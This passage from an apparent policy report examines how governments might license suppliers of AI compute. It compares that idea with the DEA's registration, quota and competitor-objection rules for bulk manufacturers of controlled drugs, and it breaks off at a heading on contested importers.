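# Licensing the suppliers of compute for frontier AI

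## What is a compute supplier, and what would licensing one mean?

Licensing compute suppliers would require firms that sell or rent out computing power for AI in bulk to get a government's permission to do business. "Compute" means that computing power, whether a company owns the hardware or rents it. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, use it in huge quantities. OpenAI alone was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates who makes, owns and uses AI hardware. Only a handful of firms can supply that much.

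### From the chip designer to the cloud customer

An AI chip, also called an accelerator or GPU, is a processor specialised for the arithmetic of neural networks. It begins as a design, and the largest designers are Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, with Nvidia far ahead. Chuang and Kuo, in *Broadcom and Marvell land major AI accelerator orders, TSMC remains key manufacturer*, put Nvidia's share of the GPU market above 90 percent in October 2025, but that market excludes the specialised processors that Google and Amazon design for themselves. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia to consume 77% of wafers used for AI processors in 2025* gives Nvidia's projected 2025 share of the silicon wafers used for all AI processors as 77 percent.

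None of the four manufactures its own designs. They send them to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies on silicon discs called wafers. The foundry is nearly always TSMC of Taiwan, which has about 90 percent of the world's advanced chip manufacturing capacity by Epoch AI's estimate. TSMC in turn depends on extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines made only by the Dutch company ASML (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2024).

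To make an AI chip, a packaging plant mounts a processor next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. The memory comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, and TSMC again controls essentially all of the packaging process, known as CoWoS, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*. If a DigiTimes report cited in Zuhair's *NVIDIA Alone Has TSMC’s Advanced Packaging Lines Booked for Several Years Ahead* is correct, Nvidia has reserved more than half of that packaging capacity for 2026.

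The packaging stage deserves more attention than it usually gets, because an inspector could count AI chips more easily there than at the foundry. Epoch AI found that in 2025 the four big designers took over 90 percent of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12 percent of its advanced processor wafers. Most of an advanced foundry line's output is therefore something else, such as phone processors, while a CoWoS line makes little besides AI chips.

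Finished chips then go into servers. The designer's direct customer at this point can be a server assembler rather than the company that will run the machines, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes, so a designer's sales records do not always reach the final owner. The servers end up in data centres, and here five companies dominate: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, the "hyperscalers", held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, on Epoch AI's figures. (These are estimates from company disclosures and analysts' reports, and they leave out smuggled chips.)

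The cloud customer is last in the chain and uses the hardware over a network. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all the compute they use from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and a specialist firm called CoreWeave. Microsoft also rents some capacity from smaller cloud firms and rents it out again to its own customers, so the company that owns a chip may be two contracts away from the person using it.

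The stages of this chain with the fewest firms are also the furthest from the user. TSMC has almost no competitors, but it cannot tell from Nvidia's order what model somebody will train in two years' time. A cloud company has dozens of competitors and knows its customer's name, bills and hours of use. A licence at the top of the chain would be cheap to administer because it would bind so few firms, but those firms would know very little about what anyone does with the chips.

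### Suppliers and self-suppliers

A compute supplier here means a firm that provides AI chips, servers or rented computing power to others in bulk. A developer that owns the chips it trains on is a self-supplier. Several of the largest firms are both.

Google both uses its own compute and rents it out. It holds around 25 percent of all the compute sold since 2022, and around three quarters of that consists of its own TPU chips, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?*. Google uses some of this capacity to train models at Google DeepMind and some to rank advertisements and search results, and it rents some to customers, including Anthropic. A firm can also start renting out compute that it previously kept for its own use. Epoch AI reports that xAI was once the only large stand-alone developer that owned most of the compute it used, but SpaceX then bought it and by September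 2026 was renting out part of its data-centre capacity to customers including Anthropic and Google. A licensing law that applied only to dealings with outsiders would not have covered xAI while it used its chips only for itself, but would have covered SpaceX as soon as it began renting out capacity, even if the models trained there were no more dangerous than before.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) defines "compute providers" to include firms that supply mainly their own divisions, because otherwise an AI company could escape the rules by describing its use as internal. The drawback is that "supplier" no longer has its normal meaning, and a regulator has to write obligations for a firm that is its own customer.

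Most of the compute that suppliers provide does not go to frontier laboratories. Epoch AI estimates that roughly 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation worldwide at the end of 2025. Its median estimates for the five leading developers (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's laboratory and SpaceX's) add up to about 6.1 million. A duty covering a supplier's whole business would therefore fall largely on work that nobody proposes to license, such as recommendation systems and the work of smaller companies.

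### Counting compute: FLOP and TPP

One of the two units commonly used in rules about compute is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as one multiplication. The total number of FLOPs in a training run measures how much computation went into a model, much as kilowatt-hours measure how much electricity a building has used. The Biden administration's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

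Total processing performance, or TPP, describes a chip instead of a training run. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, uses it to grade chips by power. The calculation multiplies the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it operates on. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so:

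989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

TPP includes bit length because the same chip processes 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and a vendor could advertise the higher speed as though the chip were twice as powerful. Multiplying speed by bit length gives about the same TPP in either case.

Applicants for an export licence add up the total processing performance (TPP) of every chip in a shipment or data centre, according to the regulations as reprinted on the website CustomsMobile. A cluster of 100,000 H100s has an aggregate TPP of about 1.58 billion.

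The two units are related by running time. At peak speed, those 100,000 chips would perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in a little under 12 days. Real training runs never sustain peak speed, and at 40 percent of it the job would take about a month. TPP therefore sets an upper limit on what a customer could do in a given period but doesn't show what the customer did.

### Notification, registration, licence and permit

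People use these words loosely, and the differences decide how much power an agency has.

Notification is the lightest requirement, under which someone tells the authority what they are about to do and then does it. The organiser of a protest march in England gives the police written notice of the date and route, but needs no permission to march. Registration puts a person or thing on an official list. A car owner registers the car so that the state can find out whose it is, and the clerk does not decide whether the owner should have one. In 2023 the magazine Asterisk published a proposal for a similar registry of advanced chips, in which each chip's entry would be updated whenever the chip changed hands.

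A licence is permission that a person must hold before they can lawfully carry out an activity. A bar, for example, needs a licence to sell alcohol. The licensing authority can refuse the licence, attach conditions about closing time, and suspend or revoke it when the owner serves minors. In many places the neighbours may also object before the authority grants it. This is an example of an objection right, which in the following sections means a legal right to contest someone else's application by commenting in writing, taking part in a hearing or forcing one to be held.

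A permit for a single transaction approves one deal without changing the firm's general standing. A haulier with an oversize load gets a permit for that load on that route, and applies again for the next. American export "licences" for AI chips are permits of this kind, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) approves a particular export to a particular recipient. Nvidia needs such approval for a sale to Shanghai, but it needs no comparable approval to be in the business of selling chips. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) moved applications to sell certain chips to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. One of the conditions in the Federal Register is that shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what goes to customers for use in the United States.

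Official labels are a poor guide to whether a scheme amounts to licensing. In US drug law, for example, "registration" follows a review of the public interest and works as a licence. It also matters who has to hold the permission. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a June 2025 brief from the UN Scientific Advisory Board, describes a scheme in which developers notify a government before a large training run, and compute providers check that they have done so before granting access. The scheme could develop into licensing, but the developer would hold the licence and the supplier would control access. Licensing the supplier is a different proposal, although the two could operate together.

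### Why regulators look to compute

The general case comes from Sastry and colleagues, nineteen authors who say they disagree among themselves about which policies are desirable. They start from the importance of compute to the strongest models. The amount used to train notable systems doubled about every six months in the years before they wrote, while the computing power a dollar buys doubled only every two years or more. Developers made up the difference by buying more chips, and very large purchases are hard to hide.

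They then list four properties of compute. It is *detectable*, because a cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts and the buildings cost up to several billion dollars. It is *excludable*, because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm. It is *quantifiable* in units like those above. Its supply is *concentrated*, as the chain from ASML to the hyperscalers shows. Data, algorithms and skilled people are each weaker on at least some of these properties. The argument also has a precedent in chemical controls, where governments supervise the precursors of chemical weapons before any weapon is made.

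The case for supervising compute is strongest for large training runs. Sastry and colleagues concede that supervision gets weaker once training is over, because running a copy of a finished model takes far fewer chips, and thieves can copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) and run it wherever they like. They also concede that the amount of compute is only a rough measure of danger, because better algorithms get more out of the same chips, and a narrow model for, say, biology may be dangerous at a scale no threshold would catch. Finding a data centre does not reveal which models are running in it. Somebody inside has to report that, and the supplier is in a position to do so.

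### Diversion control and use governance

A supplier's licence could serve either of two purposes, and the arguments for one do not automatically support the other.

Diversion occurs when a controlled item, or access to it, passes from lawful channels to people who are not allowed to have it. Diversion control consists of rules about who receives the item and records of where it goes. For example, early in the supply chain, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set extra due-diligence procedures for foundries and for the firms that assemble and test chips.

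Use governance covers what someone who lawfully holds or rents compute may do with it, and the checks that enforce those limits. Under the Asterisk proposal, for example, anyone with a large number of chips would register each big training run in advance, stating what they meant to train, what safety measures were in place and which tests they would run on the result.

Suppose a trader in Singapore resells a crate of H100s to a Chinese institute that is barred from buying them and wants them for weather forecasting. This is diversion, even though the use is harmless. Now suppose an American company whose ownership raises no concerns rents the same number of chips in Virginia and trains a model that is very good at breaking into hospital networks. Even a perfect system of diversion control would not catch this, because no chips were diverted.

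Rented compute somewhat blurs the line between controlling who gets compute and controlling what they do with it. A barred company that gets remote access to chips in a permitted country has the full benefit of them without receiving any hardware. The China export conditions of January 2026 therefore require the recipient of the chips to check who its own users are, known as "know-your-customer" checks, to keep unauthorised parties from logging in. These checks still only concern who the users are, but a supplier that has to identify every large customer is close to being able to ask what those customers are doing.

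The remaining questions are whether governments should license compute suppliers at all, when transaction permits already cover their most sensitive exports, and who besides the applicant and the agency may contest an application. A rival cloud company may know more about an applicant's customers than any official does, and it profits if the applicant fails. The public would be harmed by a careless supplier but will usually know very little about it. Congress and the Drug Enforcement Administration have had to settle both questions for bulk manufacturers of controlled drugs, the most common analogy for compute suppliers.

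## How does the United States register bulk drug manufacturers?

The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 requires a company to get the US federal government's permission, called registration, before it makes drugs such as morphine or fentanyl in bulk. The Act sorts drugs liable to abuse into five schedules. Schedule I contains drugs with no accepted medical use, such as heroin and LSD. Schedule II contains drugs that doctors prescribe but that people readily abuse, such as oxycodone, fentanyl and amphetamine. The controls loosen from Schedule III to Schedule V. Congress gave the Attorney General the power to register firms, and the Attorney General has delegated it to the head of the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA).

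A bulk manufacturer makes a drug's active ingredient and usually sells it to other manufacturers, which turn it into tablets, patches or injections. The bulk manufacturer is therefore several sales away from the patient.

### A chain of registered firms

The detailed rules, as of 20 July 2026, are in *Registration of Manufacturers, Distributors, and Dispensers of Controlled Substances*, part of the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. Anyone who manufactures, distributes, dispenses, imports or exports a controlled drug must first register, with a separate registration for each site.

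The chain is closed because sellers have to check their buyers. Before a manufacturer or wholesaler supplies a customer it does not know to be registered, it must make a good-faith inquiry with the DEA or the state's registration agency. An opioid may pass from an importer of poppy material to a bulk manufacturer, then to a tablet maker, a wholesaler and a pharmacy, and each buyer has a registration that its seller could look up. Unless somebody steals it, the drug leaves the chain only when a patient receives it.

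Employees, patients and haulage companies can handle the drugs without registering. Employees are covered by their employer's registration, and a manufacturer that hires a haulage company is responsible for choosing one with adequate security. Parent companies and shareholders don't have to register either unless they handle drugs themselves, even though a parent company may set the budget for guards and alarms.

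The conditions for getting a registration are strictest for bulk manufacturers:

| Applicant | Fee and term | Test | Who bears the burden of proof at a hearing on refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer, Schedule I or II | $3,699 for one year | DEA registers if this is consistent with the public interest | The applicant |
| Distributor, Schedule I or II | $1,850 for one year | DEA registers unless this is inconsistent with the public interest | DEA |
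| Pharmacy or doctor | $888 for three years | DEA registers those with state authorisation, but may refuse if this is inconsistent with the public interest | DEA |

### The public-interest test

Section 823(a) of title 21 of the U.S. Code lists six factors that the DEA must consider when a firm applies to manufacture a Schedule I or II drug. Registration must also be consistent with the country's obligations under treaties in force on 1 May 1971.

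The first factor is the maintenance of effective controls against diversion, which Congress directed the DEA to achieve by limiting importation and bulk manufacture to a number of establishments that can produce "an adequate and uninterrupted supply" under "adequately competitive conditions". A single factory would be best for preventing diversion, because every additional one adds another stock of concentrated drug and more employees who might steal it. But a sole manufacturer could charge whatever it liked, and a fire there could leave hospitals without morphine, so the DEA has to allow enough factories to maintain supply and competition.

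The statute does not make clear how strictly the DEA must limit the number of manufacturers. Under a DEA regulation, 21 CFR 1301.33(b), the agency need not turn a company away merely because fewer manufacturers could meet demand, as long as it can maintain effective controls over all of them. Suppose four companies already make enough oxycodone for the whole country and a fifth applies. The DEA does not have to reject the fifth because of the existing supply, though the company might still fail for other reasons, such as a poor security record.

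Whether competition is "adequate" is partly an economic question. The test for importers contains the same wording, and the eCFR lists the evidence that the DEA must consider when applying it: whether prices respond to changes in costs and demand, whether customers and market shares move from one manufacturer to another, and whether American prices are much higher than foreign ones. A small number of manufacturers does not by itself prove that competition is inadequate.

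Under the other factors, the DEA considers whether the applicant complies with state and local law, whether it has convictions under the drug laws, and what experience and controls it already has. It also considers whether registration would promote technical advances in making these drugs or developing new ones. That factor has little to do with diversion and could help a newcomer with a better process. The sixth factor covers anything else relevant to public health and safety, which gives the agency considerable discretion.

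The listed factors are mostly about whether the applicant can be trusted to keep the drug and account for it, and none concerns whether a particular patient should take it. Congress left out the instruction to limit the number of firms when it listed the factors for wholesalers and for manufacturers of Schedule III to V drugs. It thus restricted entry for manufacturers of the most dangerous drugs but let the number of outlets further down the supply chain grow.

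### From application to decision

An applicant files online and lists the code number of each drug it wants to make, because a registration to make morphine does not permit making fentanyl. The applicant cannot begin manufacturing until the DEA issues a certificate.

The DEA then publishes a notice in the Federal Register naming the applicant and the drug, and competitors have 60 days to comment or object. The agency may inspect the applicant's premises and ask for further documents. An applicant that does not supply them within a reasonable time loses the chance to have them considered.

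If the DEA finds that the applicant meets the standard, it must issue the certificate. If it cannot, it must serve an "order to show cause" before refusing. This document summarises the facts and law against the applicant and calls on it to appear at least 30 days later. The applicant has 30 days from receiving the order to request a hearing and answer each allegation, and any allegation it does not deny counts as admitted. An applicant that misses the deadline without good cause gives up the hearing and admits all the facts alleged.

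At the hearing, an administrative law judge, who works within the agency, takes evidence from both sides. An applicant to manufacture a Schedule I or II drug has to prove that it meets the requirements of section 823(a). If the evidence about a firm's security is evenly balanced, with two credible experts disagreeing about whether its stock records would reveal a theft, its application to make oxycodone in bulk fails because it has not proved its case. The firm would succeed on the same evidence if it were applying to distribute oxycodone wholesale, because the DEA would then have the burden of proof.

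The judge sends the record to the DEA's Administrator, who makes the final decision and issues an order with findings of fact and conclusions of law. The head of the agency that proposed the refusal therefore decides whether to refuse, although the applicant can then challenge the decision in court.

The rules on timing favour firms that are already registered. If a manufacturer applies to renew at least 45 days before its registration expires and the DEA has not decided by then, the old registration continues automatically. A new applicant has to wait for a decision, and the general rules for bulk manufacturers set no deadline for one. Congress did set a deadline for applications to grow marijuana for researchers. Under the U.S. Code, once the DEA invites more firms to apply, it has 60 days to approve a completed application or ask for more information.

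A much lighter version of registration appeared in 2026 for firms that already hold a state medical marijuana licence. The state licensing authority does most of the checking, and federal registration adds rather little. Under the eCFR, the DEA must now register such a firm unless it finds registration inconsistent with the public interest, and compliance with a robust state system is generally enough to pass. A firm that satisfies the state's security requirements also satisfies the DEA's. Firms that applied within 60 days of the rule's publication could operate while awaiting a decision. Some of the paperwork serves mainly to comply with the Single Convention, the main international treaty on narcotic drugs. For example, the DEA buys each grower's crop at a nominal price and sells it back at the same price plus an administrative fee.

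### Taking a registration away

The DEA can suspend or revoke a registration, for instance if the firm made false statements in its application. It must again serve an order to show cause and offer a hearing, and the firm normally keeps operating in the meantime. The DEA has the burden of proof in these cases, even against a bulk manufacturer.

If the Administrator finds an imminent danger to public health or safety, they may suspend the registration when they serve the order to show cause, before any hearing. The suspension order must set out the findings about the danger.

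An immediate suspension stops the business that day. The firm must hand over its certificate, order forms and import and export permits, and must deliver all its controlled drugs to the DEA or place them under seal, as the agency instructs. The suspension also covers its quotas, the amounts of each drug it may make or buy during the year. It lasts until the case is over, including any appeal to the courts, unless the Administrator withdraws it or a court dissolves it. The firm can insist on an earlier hearing, but a company with only one product might not survive the wait even if it eventually won.

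Such a suspension is riskier for the public when the firm is a bulk manufacturer than when it is a pharmacy. Customers of a closed pharmacy can often go to another one nearby. If one of a few morphine manufacturers closes, the others need larger quotas and time to use them. Anson reports in *DEA Plans Minor Cuts in Opioid Supply in 2027*, from Pain News Network, an outlet for pain patients, that drug companies can take up to six months to adjust their production and distribution schedules. Limiting the number of manufacturers therefore makes each one harder to shut down, even though it makes them easier to watch. The DEA can reduce the damage by suspending a firm's registration for a single drug, so that the firm can keep making its others.

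### Security, records and suspicious orders

A registered manufacturer must meet detailed physical security requirements. Under the eCFR, it may keep small quantities of Schedule I and II drugs in a safe, but must store larger stocks in a vault. The walls, floor and ceiling of a modern vault must be at least eight inches of reinforced concrete or something equally strong. The door must withstand ten minutes of forced entry by one person and 20 hours of attempts to manipulate the lock. The manufacturer must limit access to the storage area to as few named employees as possible, and an authorised employee must watch visitors and maintenance workers. These standards are specific enough for an inspector to check using measurements and a staff list, although the DEA may accept "substantial compliance" after reviewing the security system as a whole.

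Each transfer of a Schedule I or II drug between registrants requires an official order form. If a manufacturer discovers a theft or significant loss, it must notify the DEA in writing within one business day and file a full report within 45 days. Manufacturers and distributors also report their sales to a DEA database called ARCOS, either monthly or quarterly. Quarterly reporting can leave the DEA with figures several months old, and the agency asked firms at conferences in 2024 and 2025 to report monthly.

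The suspicious-order duty requires suppliers to monitor their customers' orders. Under 21 CFR 1301.74(b), a manufacturer or distributor must design and operate a system that identifies suspicious orders, and must inform the local DEA office when it discovers one. Suspicious orders include orders that are unusually large or small, depart substantially from a normal pattern, or are unusual in frequency. If a small-town pharmacy that normally orders 5,000 oxycodone tablets a month asks for 40,000, the wholesaler should report it.

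The regulation contains no numbers, so each supplier decides what counts as unusual, and it loses a sale if it decides strictly. A system that compares customers only with their own past could miss the worst of them, because a pharmacy that has ordered far too much every month for years may not stand out from its own pattern. The paragraph on suspicious orders requires only a report and does not mention holding back the shipment. But suppliers must still maintain effective controls against diversion, so one that reports an order and ships it anyway may still breach that general duty.

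### Oxycodone, from the national quota to the pharmacy

A registration allows a manufacturer to make a particular drug, and a quota limits how much. For every Schedule I and II drug, the DEA sets an aggregate production quota, the total that all manufacturers in the United States may produce in a calendar year. This total has to cover medical, scientific and industrial needs, lawful exports and reserve stocks.

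The DEA's *Established Aggregate Production Quotas for Schedule I and II Controlled Substances* (2026) sets a quota of 50,237,652 grams (about 50 tonnes) for oxycodone to be sold as oxycodone, enough for about five billion 10-milligram tablets. A separate quota of 437,827 grams covers oxycodone that manufacturers will convert into other substances. Manufacturers make oxycodone from thebaine, a substance found in opium poppies. Thebaine is also a Schedule II drug, with a quota of about 57 tonnes, so the controls begin before there is any oxycodone to divert.

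The DEA bases these figures on sales and stock data from manufacturers, the ARCOS reports, prescription data bought from the company IQVIA, and a forecast of medical use from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Under a 2018 law, it must also estimate how much of five opioids, including oxycodone, is diverted. Its indicators of diversion include over-prescribing, cash payments and "doctor shopping", in which a patient collects prescriptions from several doctors. Commenters on the 2026 quotas pointed out that patients whose doctor has retired, or who have lost their health insurance, can look the same in the data. The DEA replied that in its experience such cases were too few to affect the estimate much, but it gave no count.

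The resulting quota for 2026 was more than 6 percent lower than the year before, according to Anson's *DEA Cuts Oxycodone Supply, But Raises Production of Morphine in Surprise Move* (2026). It came out on 5 January, 35 days after the legal deadline. For 2027 the DEA has proposed a further cut of only 0.81 percent, to about 49.8 million grams, although the FDA expects medical use of Schedule II opioids to fall by an average of 9.68 percent. Anson objects that use is a poor measure of need, because doctors may be writing fewer prescriptions while just as many patients are in pain.

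The national total does not specify how much each company may make, so the DEA also issues individual quotas. A manufacturing quota limits how much one bulk manufacturer may produce, and a procurement quota limits how much a tablet maker may buy to turn into tablets. Under the U.S. Code, registration does not entitle a manufacturer to exceed its manufacturing quota. The DEA does not release the data behind individual quotas because they include confidential business information.

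A tablet maker with a procurement quota of 2,000 kilograms of oxycodone might order 500 kilograms from a bulk manufacturer. The manufacturer confirms that the buyer is registered, considers whether the order is suspicious, fills it against an official order form and reports the sale to ARCOS. The tablet maker then has 1,500 kilograms of its quota left and enough oxycodone to make 50 million 10-milligram tablets. It sells the tablets to wholesalers, which sell them to pharmacies. The sellers make the same checks on registration and suspicious orders, but no quota limits how much an individual pharmacy may buy.

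Wholesalers often set their own limits. Pharmacists and patients told the DEA that since the national settlements of opioid lawsuits, wholesalers had increasingly capped pharmacies' orders, and that a pharmacy that asked for more could have its order refused or its contract ended. Other wholesalers might then see the lost contract as a warning sign. The DEA answered that its quotas don't limit what pharmacies order. This is correct, but it doesn't help a pharmacy whose wholesaler refuses orders to avoid lawsuits. The wholesalers' limits may also help explain why patients reported visiting several pharmacies to fill one prescription when the FDA listed no nationwide shortage of oxycodone products. These accounts come from people who chose to write in, so they don't show how common the problem is.

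The DEA can also set quotas wrongly or change them too slowly. Anson reports a shortage of injectable hydromorphone, an opioid that hospitals use in surgery, after exports rose by 142 percent. The DEA allowed manufacturers to produce more in the last months of 2026 and has proposed a quota 20.8 percent higher for 2027. In May 2026 it also proposed new quota rules to help it anticipate shortages, under which it would collect more data on manufacturers' production cycles and divide some quota categories more finely. Wosińska and Graham (2026), in *Comments on DEA's proposed rule on manufacturing and procurement quotas*, argue that the agency has misdiagnosed the problem.

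### The prescription

Most of the rules up to this point are meant to prevent diversion, but at the pharmacy, a rule also limits what the drug can be prescribed for. Under 21 CFR 1306.04, a prescription for a controlled drug is valid only if a practitioner issues it for a legitimate medical purpose in the usual course of professional practice. The prescriber is mainly responsible for this, and the pharmacist who fills the prescription has a "corresponding responsibility".

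A prescription can be unlawful because of its purpose, even if every firm in the chain was entitled to handle the drug and every record is in order. For example, a registered doctor might prescribe the same drug to two people, and the same registered pharmacy might give each of them a bottle of 60 tablets. If one has just had a knee replaced and the other has told the doctor that he intends to sell the tablets, only the second prescription is unlawful.

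Only someone who knows why the patient wants the drug can apply this rule. The bulk manufacturer does not know and has no duty to find out, since its checks concern its own customers. A doctor can examine the patient, ask questions and refuse to prescribe, and can lose their state licence for prescribing improperly. The DEA does not approve individual prescriptions and maintains that its regulations do not restrict the amount or type of medication that licensed practitioners can prescribe. Doctors therefore limit use by applying a professional standard case by case, and can be punished afterwards if they breach it.

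Because the standard is a matter of judgement, doctors may prescribe much less than it allows. Many of the chronic pain patients who commented on the 2026 quotas said that doctors were under-prescribing opioids for fear of prosecution. The DEA replied by citing its 2006 policy statement, which supported prescribing for the legitimate treatment of pain within accepted medical standards.

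## Who may object to a drug registration, and what have objections achieved?

The DEA announces applications to make Schedule I and II drugs in bulk in the Federal Register, but only competitors have the right to object. These are companies that are registered, or have applied, to make the same drug in bulk. A hospital that buys morphine has no right to object to a new morphine factory. Neither do the people who live beside it, although neighbours can often object to a proposed bar.

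### The right to comment

Under 21 CFR 1301.33(a), the DEA must mail each notice to the companies entitled to object, and the 60-day comment period starts when the notice is published in the Federal Register. The right to object is specific to each drug, so a company that makes only fentanyl cannot object to an application for morphine. The right also covers renewals, which bulk manufacturers file every year, so a competitor that fails to block a company's registration can object again at the next renewal.

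The restriction can exclude people with useful knowledge. When a company applied in 2020 to supply marijuana ingredients to researchers, the DEA invited comments only from registered bulk manufacturers and other applicants. The researchers might have known better than anyone whether the existing supply was good enough. They could still have written to the agency, but the regulation gave them no right to comment.

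A competitor's objection doesn't lead to a hearing by itself, because the DEA holds one only if it moves to refuse the application and the applicant asks for a hearing. Competitors can then join by filing a notice of appearance within 30 days. If the DEA decides to grant the application, competitors have no chance to call witnesses.

Competitors have more power over a company that wants to import a drug than over one that wants to manufacture it. In 21 U.S.C. 958(i), Congress required the DEA to offer existing bulk manufacturers of the substance "an opportunity for a hearing" before it registers an importer. The implementing rule, *Application for importation of Schedule I and II substances* in the eCFR, extends this right to other applicants. Objectors have 30 days, half the time allowed for a manufacturer's application, but if they request a hearing when they object, the DEA must hold one.

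### How competitors lost the power to force hearings on manufacturers

Until July 1995, competitors could force a hearing on a new bulk manufacturer too. This right came from a DEA regulation, so the agency could abolish it without going to Congress.

In October 1993 the DEA proposed to hold hearings on manufacturers and importers only when it considered them necessary for gathering evidence. Several commenters pointed out that it could not do this for importers, because the statute guaranteed those hearings. The agency dropped the change for importers but went further on manufacturers. Its *Registration of Manufacturers and Importers of Controlled Substances* (1994) proposed to end competitors' right to a hearing altogether. The DEA said companies had abused this right to deter or delay new entrants and had retaliated against one another by opposing annual renewals.

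The DEA also stated that its Administrator had never denied an application solely because granting it would increase the danger of diversion or harm domestic competition. These are the two objections an established manufacturer would most naturally raise.

A hearing forced by a competitor also could not end in a refusal, because the applicant was entitled to its own hearing before any refusal. An objector who won the first hearing would therefore have won only a second one, on many of the same issues.

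Seven parties commented on the two proposals, two in favour and five against. The DEA answered them in its final rule, *Registration of Manufacturers and Importers of Controlled Substances* (1995). One supporter, which had itself applied for registration, described how established manufacturers used hearings to keep out or delay competitors. Two opponents replied that the record did not show abuse, since in 20 years the agency had held as few as five hearings on importers or bulk manufacturers at the request of an existing registrant.

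The count of five hearings would miss any company that never applied because it expected years of litigation. But the DEA had no figures for such companies. It relied on two examples from a supporter, and on one opponent's admission that the objections in an earlier hearing involving its own subsidiary "lacked substantive merit". It ultimately justified the rule as a way to discourage "potential future abuse", which is much easier to defend than a claim that abuse had been common.

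Three commenters argued that Congress wanted the DEA to limit the number of bulk manufacturers. One of them cited international agreements and a 1960 law on narcotics manufacturing, and another commenter thought that the agency could not register anyone new while supply and competition were adequate. The DEA called the arguments about Congress's intentions persuasive but irrelevant, because Congress had given competitors a hearing in the case of importers but not manufacturers. Another opponent feared that "opportunistic" manufacturers would make whatever was briefly profitable and feel no obligation to supply the American market. The agency answered that it would judge every applicant by the same statutory factors as before.

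The opponents had stronger arguments about information. Three said that competitors supply useful facts which an agency with limited resources might not discover, and the DEA acknowledged that outside parties had a "critical role". Four said that written comments were a poor substitute for witnesses and cross-examination, or that the time for writing them was too short. The DEA agreed that comments could not replace testimony, but thought it unfair to put an applicant through a hearing without some evidence that one was needed. It also wanted to stop companies from using hearings to obtain their competitors' marketing and pricing data. However, it kept the comment period at 60 days, after proposing 30 the year before.

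Two commenters suggested a compromise in which the DEA would keep the hearings but dismiss weak objections early, or require objectors to put their case in writing first. The agency replied that its rule achieved both, since competitors would have to submit substantive comments and it would start proceedings only when it had good reason to refuse an application. But the rule lets the DEA decide whether anyone can challenge its view of an applicant at a hearing. Under the compromise, an objector with strong evidence could have insisted on a hearing even if the agency's staff disagreed.

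Four commenters asked for a hearing on the abolition of hearings. The DEA said that the law did not require one.

### Mallinckrodt and the Ritalin market

The drug company Mallinckrodt used the new rule on the day it took effect. Judge Sentelle (1998) described the history in *MD Pharmaceutical, Inc. v. Drug Enforcement Administration*, an opinion for the federal appeals court in Washington. In May 1994 the DEA announced that Mallinckrodt had applied to make methylphenidate, best known as Ritalin. MD Pharmaceutical, which already made the drug, demanded a hearing. Mallinckrodt filed a second application in January 1995, MD objected again, and an administrative law judge heard four days of evidence that May.

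The judge had not yet ruled when the new regulation took effect on 20 July. That day Mallinckrodt withdrew both applications and filed a third. MD protested that this was a trick to escape the hearing, but the DEA allowed it and the judge closed the case. MD could now only write comments, in which it alleged that Mallinckrodt had a history of breaking DEA and Food and Drug Administration rules and argued that the market was already competitive. Mallinckrodt filed a fourth application in January 1996 to add other drugs, and the DEA granted it in July.

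The dispute had lasted about 26 months by then, including almost 12 after the hearing was abandoned. After losing its right to a hearing, MD still had some means of opposing the application, and the DEA still moved slowly.

The objections did force the agency to explain its decision, which ran to almost eight columns of the Federal Register, most of them answers to MD. On diversion, DEA (1996) replied that methylphenidate was being diverted through careless prescribing and illegal sales by health professionals and users, and that there was little evidence of diversion from the bulk manufacturers. On competition, it replied that the law did not require proof that a new manufacturer would improve the market. The same page carries the agency's one-paragraph approval of MD's own application to make methylphenidate, on which nobody had commented.

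MD then sued. The DEA argued that a competitor had no right to sue, and lost on that point. Sentelle held that the Controlled Substances Act restricts entry to a market, so companies already in it have an interest in enforcing the restriction, even if their motives are selfish. Drug manufacturers have a particular reason to enforce it, because every newcomer takes part of the national quota.

MD lost on every other issue. The court asked only whether the DEA had considered the relevant factors and given a reasonable explanation, and found that it had. The court also held that MD had no right to see the whole file. The DEA had withheld five of the fifteen documents, including a letter admonishing Mallinckrodt and Mallinckrodt's reply. These were probably the documents MD most needed, because it was trying to prove that Mallinckrodt had a poor compliance record.

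### What the hearing requests in recent notices mean

The DEA's *Bulk Manufacturer of Controlled Substances Application* (2016), a notice about Patheon API Manufacturing, invited only written comments and objections. By early 2021, the DEA had added a sentence telling the companies it invited to comment that they "may also file a written request for a hearing". A 2024 notice of an application from American Radiolabeled Chem still included the sentence. Anyone who reads a recent notice could conclude that competitors have regained their old power.

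The regulations had not changed to match. As of July 2026, the eCFR's list of provisions that can entitle a person to a hearing covers research on Schedule I drugs, importers, applicants facing refusal and registrants facing suspension or revocation. It omits section 1301.33, which governs competitors' objections to bulk manufacturers. A competitor can therefore request a hearing, but no provision obliges the DEA to grant one. The new sentence closely follows the rule for importers, so the agency may have copied it from the notices it issues for them.

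The mistake could hurt a competitor that saved its best evidence for a hearing. MD made a similar error after the 1995 hearing collapsed. It complained in court that the DEA had ignored the evidence from the four days of the hearing, and Sentelle answered that MD could have attached that evidence to its later comments.

### Three contested importers

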